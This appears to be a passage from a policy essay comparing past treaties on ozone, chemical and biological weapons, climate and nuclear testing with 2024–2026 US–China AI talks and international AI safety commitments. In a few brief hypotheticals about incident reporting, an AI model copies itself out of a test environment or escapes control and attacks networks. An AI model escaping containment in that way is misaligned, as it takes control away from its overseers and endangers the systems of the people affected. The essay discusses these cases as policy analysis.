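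Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with chemicals that did less damage to ozone and then with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the reduction will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026), the UN weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, though natural variation also affects individual years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that space debris and emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products could delay full recovery by up to a decade. The original protocol did not exempt this industrial use, but members added an exemption in a later revision. The reviews have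 continued, and the next assessment is due by 31 December 2026, according to NOAA (2024), the American atmospheric agency.

Ozone is the best example of the stepping-stone reading, although it was a relatively easy problem. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were affordable, and the scientific evidence became much stronger just as the talks began. These advantages would have favoured strict limits in any case, but the voting procedure let governments adopt them sooner.

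### Chemical and biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy had joined the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

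In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons first, because a chemical ban would be harder to verify and armies valued chemical weapons more. The Soviet Union and several non-aligned countries objected at first that separating the two would reduce the pressure for a chemical ban. This was the safety-valve argument, and for a long time events seemed to support it. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, committed governments to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, but the chemical treaty took another 21 years.

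The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went further than the 1963 test ban because it prohibited an entire class of weapons. But President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little further change from the United States. It provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

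The Soviet government soon violated the convention on a large scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

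The treaty did harm by falsely reassuring other governments, which made a huge illegal programme easier to overlook. It did not lead the United States to disarm, since Nixon had already decided to do so. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington keeps observing arms agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That criticism is fair here, although American officials saw little military value in resuming their own programme.

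The lack of inspections also left Moscow misinformed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their abandoned facilities in 1991. Inspections might have weakened one of the Soviet programme's main justifications.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. It requires members to destroy their stocks, and an international organization sends inspectors to military and industrial sites. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023. Violations still occur, and Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

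Several changes made this treaty possible. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s showed that the danger was current, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and the end of the Cold War reduced mistrust. The 1972 promise helped keep the subject on the agenda, but it could not have overcome Soviet resistance to inspections. For the same reason, the 1972 convention probably did not delay a chemical ban by much.

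The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent six years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets. The early agreement therefore produced a complete legal ban on biological weapons but no lasting progress on verification.

### Climate: repeated steps toward a distant goal

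Climate agreements began, like those on ozone, with a broad framework. The later steps changed the form of the obligations as well as their size:

| Agreement | Main obligation | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | Industrial countries aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 | The target was not binding |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries cut emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–12 | The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no targets |
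| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country sets a target and submits a new one every five years | Countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them |

The countries that stayed in Kyoto generally met their targets, some by buying credits from elsewhere. But many former communist countries had met theirs in advance because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, so compliance was often the shallow kind that Downs and colleagues described.

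The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. A UNEP assessment of October 2026, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a substantial margin. To bring warming back to that level by 2100, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new national plans would cut emissions by 11 to 15% if governments carried them out in full. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* puts that cut at no more than a third of what is needed.

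These figures do not show that Paris made matters worse. UNEP finds that climate policies have reduced emissions and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Wind and solar power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But the agreement's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of cheaper solar panels, which would have attracted buyers anyway.

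Scientific review alone was not enough. Climate scientists have produced major international assessments since 1990, and members of the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years. Each country's new target is supposed to be more ambitious than its last, but the other members can't vote to raise it. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, experts' findings could lead to binding limits within months.

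The underlying problem is also much harder. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some countries depend on selling them. Governments could replace the coolant in refrigerators without making refrigerators unaffordable, but for most of the time since 1992 they had no equally convenient replacement for coal, oil and gas.

### Why inspections can make an agreement harder

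Arms control has an additional difficulty, because the information that proves a country's compliance can also help an enemy attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats this as the main obstacle to limits on weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspected country becomes vulnerable.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*. The deal saves the two sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can offer up to that saving, *S*, as a reward for compliance. Success would give the cheater an advantage of *G* over what it would have after punishment. Leaving out the lower value of future gains, an agreement can hold if:

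[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. Suppose that *S* is 40, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If each attempt to arm has a 20% chance of success, the other side needs at least a 31% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 40%, the required chance of detection rises to 92%. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

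If spies and satellites can provide that much information, the two sides can agree without inspections. If not, they need inspections that both consider safe. Coe and Vaynman apply this to several cases:

| Weapons | Could rivals monitor them without help? | Did inspections seem safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, because shipbuilding was slow and hard to hide | Inspections were unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
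| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No, because civilian aircraft and factories could serve military purposes | No | No limits |
| Iraqi weapons programmes, 1990s | No | No | No lasting agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers could move | No | No agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Yes, under a narrower plan | A treaty with inspections |

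Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and information about the palaces could have helped it do so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

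The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can reduce this conflict. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they did not want Soviet inspectors to have such access to American factories. They later limited the plan to one production site and designed a sensor to identify banned missiles without revealing details of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their military had exaggerated the danger.

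The model fits the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty well, because each side could monitor atmospheric tests from a distance, while a ban on underground tests seemed to need the inspectors that Khrushchev feared. That difference would explain why the governments agreed only to a partial ban, even if the treaty had no effect on public pressure. Compliance with the atmospheric ban could not remove Khrushchev's objection to inspectors.

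The model also suggests that later steps may be harder than early ones. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none. Two rivals could keep a series of modest agreements and still be unable to accept the inspections that a complete ban would require.

But monitoring does not explain every failure, because better monitoring helps only if both sides would rather stop building or testing weapons. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT after the failed freeze proposal of 1964 mainly to satellites, but according to the diplomatic record, the Soviet Union's growing arsenal also played an important role. Advances in seismology did not bring a full test ban in 1974.

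*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain the difference between chemical and biological weapons. It argues that arms control is hardest when military uses closely resemble civilian ones and the technology is common throughout the economy. A military chemical arsenal usually requires tons of material, while a laboratory can grow dangerous microbes from a tiny sample with the same equipment it uses for vaccines. Inspectors would have to see a great deal to be confident that no biological weapons work was taking place.

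### Which treaties people remember

The usual examples can make small beginnings look more successful than they are. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned shells designed solely to spread poisonous gas, but it did not prevent extensive gas warfare in the First World War. Accounts of chemical weapons bans often begin in 1925, after that failure. Another 1899 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Governments renewed it in 1907 until the end of the next peace conference, which never took place. The parties to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, promised further talks to prevent an arms race there, but no stronger treaty followed.

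A second bias makes starting small look less effective than it is. Governments tend to start with weak agreements when a problem is hard, and hard problems are less likely to lead to strict limits, whatever the first agreement says.

Suppose there are 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. Governments eventually reach deep limits on 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and the first treaty has no effect on the outcome. They begin with a weak treaty on 10 of the easy problems and 40 of the hard ones:

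| First treaty | Problems | Reach deep limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Strong | 50 | 34 | 68% |

In this example, weak treaties appear to halve the chance of success even though they have no effect on it. If people remembered every success but only a quarter of the failures, they would recall 16 weak treaties that led to deep limits and 8 or 9 that did not, a success rate of about 65%. Weak treaties that look harmful in a complete list can therefore look helpful in a list of famous cases.

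Some problems are harder to solve than others, which affects both Downs's survey of environmental agreements, in which those that began with soft commitments achieved less, and any comparison between ozone and climate. A fairer study would compare problems of similar difficulty and include treaties that led to nothing further, but researchers would still have to judge how difficult each problem was before they knew the outcome.

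War on the Rocks reports that, across a broader range of cases, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, contrary to Gray's view that arms control simply follows good relations. Domestic change may matter more than good relations. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, describes how new leaders or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections fits this pattern.

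### What the 1963 test ban lacked

The ozone treaty had several features that made deeper limits easier to adopt. The test ban had almost none of them:

| Agreement | Scheduled review | How members can tighten it | Cost of staying out | Alternative to the restricted activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | At least every four years | A two-thirds vote binds everyone, for chemicals already listed | Loss of trade | New coolants, often from the same companies |
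| Biological weapons, 1972 | One conference required after five years | Amendments bind only countries that accept them | None | Other weapons |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Every five years | Members can add chemicals to the inspection lists without a new treaty | Loss of some trade | Other weapons |
| Climate, 2015 | Every five years | Each country sets its own target | None | Renewable energy, which became cheap only recently |
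| Nuclear tests, 1963 | None | A majority that includes all three original parties | None | Underground tests |

The original parties' veto was decisive when other countries tried to extend the test ban. Under the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), one-third of the members can demand a conference on an amendment. Mexico began a campaign in 1985 to use this rule to turn the treaty into a full test ban. According to the United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994), 100 of the 117 members attended the conference in January 1991, and most favoured the idea. Britain and the United States objected, partly because they thought an amendment could not deal adequately with verification. The conference voted 74 to 2 only to ask its president to continue consultations, whereas the stricter ozone limits took effect seven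 weeks later.

Neither superpower would have accepted the ozone treaty's voting rule in 1963, because it would have let a majority of other countries decide whether they could test nuclear weapons. Either could also have left the test ban treaty on three months' notice. Even the ozone rule gave large consumers more weight, though no single country could block a change. A strong tightening clause is therefore partly a sign that governments already expect to go further.

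The alternative each treaty left open also mattered. A complete ban on CFCs was good business for DuPont, but a full test ban threatened the American weapons laboratories, which depended on underground tests.

Regular scientific review would have been more realistic in 1963. Governments could have agreed to convene seismologists every few years to report on how well they could identify underground explosions, without promising to accept any particular conclusion. This might have helped prevent mistakes made in secret, like the American overestimate of Soviet earthquakes. The Geneva disarmament conference did not establish an international group of seismic experts until 1976, and the group ran its first trial exchange of data in 1984. An earlier start would have made verification a less convincing excuse for continuing to test, though it could not have made either superpower want to stop.

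## The US–China agreements on AI

The 1963 test ban was hard to tighten, but it prohibited something specific. The United States and China have agreed on much less about artificial intelligence. Since 2024 they have endorsed human control over some military decisions, begun talks on AI's risks and benefits, and promised a communication line for reporting incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on how capable its AI systems may become or how fast its companies may develop them.

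### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. According to the separate accounts the two governments published afterwards, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments announced no date for another meeting, and no second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

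Both governments reported that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up little by agreeing to this, because it had adopted the same policy in 2022. The statement also leaves a major risk unaddressed, since a leader who orders a strike because an AI system has mistakenly reported incoming missiles is still in control of the decision. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see how much it relies on AI.

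### The September 2026 agreement

The next steps came under President Donald Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026. After their Beijing summit in May, China announced an AI dialogue without saying when it would start. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

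The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. They came 28 months after the Geneva meeting, with a different American president and different ministries in charge. The Geneva meeting apparently left no standing body for the new officials to take over, so it is a weak example of a small agreement keeping people and contacts in place.

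Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the September talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi then spent three days in Washington. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, the last day of the visit, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which devote about three sentences to AI. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, a term neither text defines. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text keeps the usual term. The White House promised the next exchange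 "by November" and Beijing promised it "in November".

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This separate arrangement would be useful because the first people to respond to a military accident involving AI might not recognize it as an AI incident.

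China has not presented the dialogue as a substitute for wider rules. On 28 September, a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

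### What November settled

The two sides were supposed to take up the difficult details in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that people close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a lack of time in September. According to the article, the next round should first define what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The two sides would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Beijing also wanted more countries to have a voice.

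Bessent described a similar but softer agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

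Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

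It is therefore unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it promised. But no public account of a separate meeting of officials seems to have appeared by early December. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. Neither government has announced what would trigger an alert, who would receive it or how the other side should respond.

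By the American account, the meeting did produce a new pledge on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent describes the pledge in two ways. One version requires humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes, while the other requires human involvement only before a major military operation. A missile defence system that fires on its own within seconds would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

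If the pledge holds, it goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The use of a nuclear weapon is at least unmistakable, but outsiders who watch a drone attack cannot tell whether an officer approved it. To find out, inspectors would have to examine the attacker's military software. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control generally, where the evidence of compliance would also help an enemy.

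The United States and China kept competing over AI during these talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

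### The AI channel and the hotline compared

Journalists and officials have often compared the AI incident channel to the 1963 hotline. So far they have little in common beyond their purpose:

| Feature | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of agreement | Signed memorandum with technical details | Separate statements by the two governments |
| Who communicates | The two leaders | Not announced |
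| When to use it | In an "emergency", which the memorandum does not define | After an "incident", which neither government has defined |
| Duty to send a warning | None until 1971 | None announced |
| Duty to reply | None | None announced |
| Duty to keep it working | Continuous operation and prompt delivery to the leader | Not announced |
| Equipment | Teleprinters, with a cable route and a radio reserve | Not announced |
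| Time from agreement to service | 71 days | 71 days had passed by 5 December, with no announcement that it was working |
| Who learns of the danger first | Usually a government or its armed forces | Often a private company |

The missing definition matters more for AI than it did for the hotline. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need a list of emergencies, because the line was for the two people who could start a nuclear war, and they could judge for themselves when to use it. An official on duty at an AI incident desk would not have the authority to make that judgment. Without a written threshold, the official would have to guess whether to message Beijing about a model that copied itself out of a test environment and was caught an hour later.

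The government might also hear about an incident too late. Most advanced American models belong to private companies, which have commercial and legal reasons to investigate before telling anyone. A California law passed in 2025 gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. That may be reasonable for a regulator studying what went wrong, but it is far too slow for warning another country about an AI system spreading through its networks.

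A useful warning might also give away secrets. If an American model escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in common software, China would need to know about the flaw to protect itself, but could also use that knowledge to attack American systems. The hotline's messages rarely posed this problem, because leaders could explain where their aircraft were going without revealing how the aircraft worked.

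The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to add a duty to warn, which they did in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Chinese negotiators apparently hoped to agree on an equivalent duty for AI within about two months.

### Unanswered calls in 1999 and 2001

China and the United States have had direct lines before, and China has sometimes declined to use them. A line between the two presidents opened in 1998. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. President Bill Clinton called the bombing a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for a week.

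On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, senior Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew several of them personally. The two armed forces had no hotline of their own until 2008, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister still refused to speak to the US secretary of defence.

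The equipment worked each time. Chinese leaders may have stayed silent because they needed time to agree on a position or wanted to show anger. American officials also say that their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a bad driver to speed, since they would prefer American ships and planes to stay away from China's coast altogether. This argument is similar to the safety-valve reading.

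The presidential line worked better when neither government had caused the problem. Clinton and Jiang used it in 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests, which worried both of them. An AI system that escaped a company's control, or that criminals used against both countries, would be more like the Indian tests. An AI-directed attack that each government suspected the other of ordering would be much more like the 1999 embassy bombing or the 2001 crisis.

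A channel can also change what silence means. Suppose that AI agents originating in China attack an American power company, and officials in Washington think it equally likely that a Chinese model has escaped control and that Beijing ordered the attack. Suppose too that Beijing would report 80% of genuine accidents and would never claim that a deliberate attack was one. If Washington then hears nothing, the chance of an accident falls from 50% to 17%:

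0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If Beijing normally reported only 20% of accidents, silence would lower the chance that an incident was an accident only from 50% to 44%. An unexplained silence is therefore more alarming on a hotline that usually works, and the past record suggests that some silences are likely. A message is also less reassuring than it looks. If a hostile Beijing would describe half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, a report of an accident would raise the chance of a real one only from 50% to 62%.

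Written procedures and regular practice matter partly because they can show each government how long the other usually takes to confirm an incident. In a hypothetical case, a government that knows its counterpart usually takes six hours has less reason to panic after three hours without confirmation.

### The argument over small steps

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on crisis communications, makes roughly this case in Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). It wants Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in Washington, also favours building up regular contact. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 support this view up to a point, since officials had little practice at the time. But the defence hotline was 15 years old when China's minister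 refused to use it in 2023. Regular contact between officials can speed up a message, but it may not make a leader willing to answer.

Former American officials offered a more self-interested argument for the talks in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) presents their view that discussing AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which would make talks worthwhile even if China could not be trusted. But the prospect of such insight also gives Beijing a good reason to say as little as possible, and Beijing could learn just as much about American weaknesses.

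Scholars at the Brookings Institution propose a modest technical exchange, and Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models is close to this. Such an exchange could serve as practice for deeper limits, because enforcing a ceiling on dangerous capabilities would require tests that both sides accepted. The superpowers learned little about counting missiles from monitoring air for fallout, but a later AI agreement could directly use experience in testing models for dangerous abilities. Sharing these tests is difficult, however, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains some information about building one.

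Among these groups, only the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the two countries to discuss a deeper limit, on the pace of AI development itself. The history of SALT suggests an obstacle, since the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze on missiles while it was behind. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making AI chips, so China would have the same reason to reject an agreement that locked in its position. Trump, meanwhile, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both countries might more easily accept a limit on pace that applied only above a very high level of capability that neither had reached.

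The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours talking to China about AI without signing any agreement. It argues that the US–Soviet hotline's value did not come from leading to treaties. This is largely right, since the hotline proved useful in 1967 but apparently did little to bring about SALT. But the advice to sign nothing does not follow so easily, because the hotline depended on signed terms. An AI channel needs at least similar written terms and a definition of an incident, neither of which would commit the United States to a treaty on AI development.

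Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy expect China to cheat. The nearest precedent partly supports this view. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also created a regular dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The dialogue had lapsed by the time a senior official of the US National Security Agency said in 2018 that China was clearly violating the promise.

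The 2015 agreement also gives some reason to doubt that such deals have large effects. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. Changes inside China, including a reorganization of its armed forces, may account for much of the decline. This is what we would expect if the agreement had no effect, and no deeper agreement followed.

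The harm from cheating depends on the agreement. A country can abuse an incident channel by staying silent or lying, but this gives it no new weapon and leaves the other side little worse off than if the channel did not exist. Secretly breaking the military pledge could give an army a real advantage, and secretly breaking a limit on developing advanced AI could be worse still. The expectation of cheating is therefore a much stronger argument against deeper limits without verification than against an incident channel.

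Some opponents resist even small steps because they expect them to lead to further limits. Once officials have agreed on what a serious loss of control is, for example, legislators can write the definition into a law, and campaigners can ask why companies may release models that risk causing one. Their resistance is only weak evidence that they are right. The Joint Chiefs also feared in 1963 that the public would relax too much, but polls showed little euphoria. Resistance can still affect the outcome, because a government may win opponents' consent with promises that make later limits harder, as Kennedy did with underground testing. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to hold AI back. There is no evidence that he said this to win support for the talks with Xi, but it could also make later limits harder if companies came to rely on it.

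### What to look for next

Bessent's speech offers slight support for the stepping-stone reading. He said that as the technology advanced, the two countries would need to engage in "new areas of risk management". Abiri suggests a concrete candidate, the requirements developers must meet before they release a system. An agreement on these requirements would move the governments from warning each other about accidents to preventing them, and would place duties on the competing companies.

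The next few steps could look much the same under all three readings, so it helps to decide in advance what would count for each:

| Reading | Developments that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Stepping-stone | The governments define a serious incident, one of them reports a real case, and the other responds usefully. Officials then use the same definitions or tests in a proposal to limit development |
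| Safety-valve | Leaders point to the channel when they reject stricter rules. Politicians who had backed such rules drop them after each announcement, while the dialogue keeps meeting without settling its definitions |
| No-effect | The talks start and stop with the trade truce. Deeper limits come only after a major accident or a change in who is ahead, and the people who negotiate them make no use of the earlier work |

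Another summit statement in favour of human control would be very weak evidence, because both governments can issue one while giving up almost nothing. Use of the channel would be stronger evidence, though even a successful warning might show only that it works as a warning system. What officials proposed afterwards, and why, would be more informative.

A collapse of the US–China trade truce would be an early test of whether the AI talks can outlast the good relations that produced them. The truce runs out in January 2027 unless Trump and Xi extend it, and they expect to meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The talks and the truce both survived the chip restrictions of 16 November, so that episode doesn't show whether the talks could continue without the truce. If both ended together, China's line for AI incidents would probably lapse, as the Geneva talks did, and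 the next administration would have to start a new dialogue.

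## Other AI agreements and public pressure since 2023

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and the leading AI companies have also made promises. If partial agreements are stepping stones, each new one should require more than the last. If they are safety valves, public pressure should ease after governments and companies sign them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the danger together and meet again. Both the United States and China signed, but the declaration set no limits on governments or companies and appointed nobody to monitor them.

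Companies promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

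On paper, the commitments restricted the competition itself, but each company set its own limit and decided whether it had reached that limit. Companies were asked only to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in these decisions. Several companies missed the deadline without penalty. Some would probably have made similar promises anyway, since Anthropic had published its own risk thresholds in September 2023, before either summit.

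The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, moved away from safety. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, and 60 of those countries signed a statement that a columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) described as doing almost nothing to make AI safer. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Several other countries that had taken part in the Bletchley process did not sign either.

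India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and organized the work under seven themes, which it called chakras. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, summed up the result in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

The most durable product of Bletchley may be the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which Britain launched at the time of the summit. The institute has remained through two changes of prime minister and now advises Andy Burnham on the risks of advanced AI. It is a good example of a small step keeping experts in place, though Britain had begun assembling the team several months before the declaration.

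### The agreements of autumn 2026

Concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety reported a surge in public attention. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for oversight of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

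Politicians responded quickly. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could help verify compliance and convene governments when AI passed certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China joined the appeal.

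Eight days later, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to maintain strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense" to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord was fairly shallow, because some of the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

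The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, including France, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

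Under the Paris Call, companies promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines, penalties or review date.

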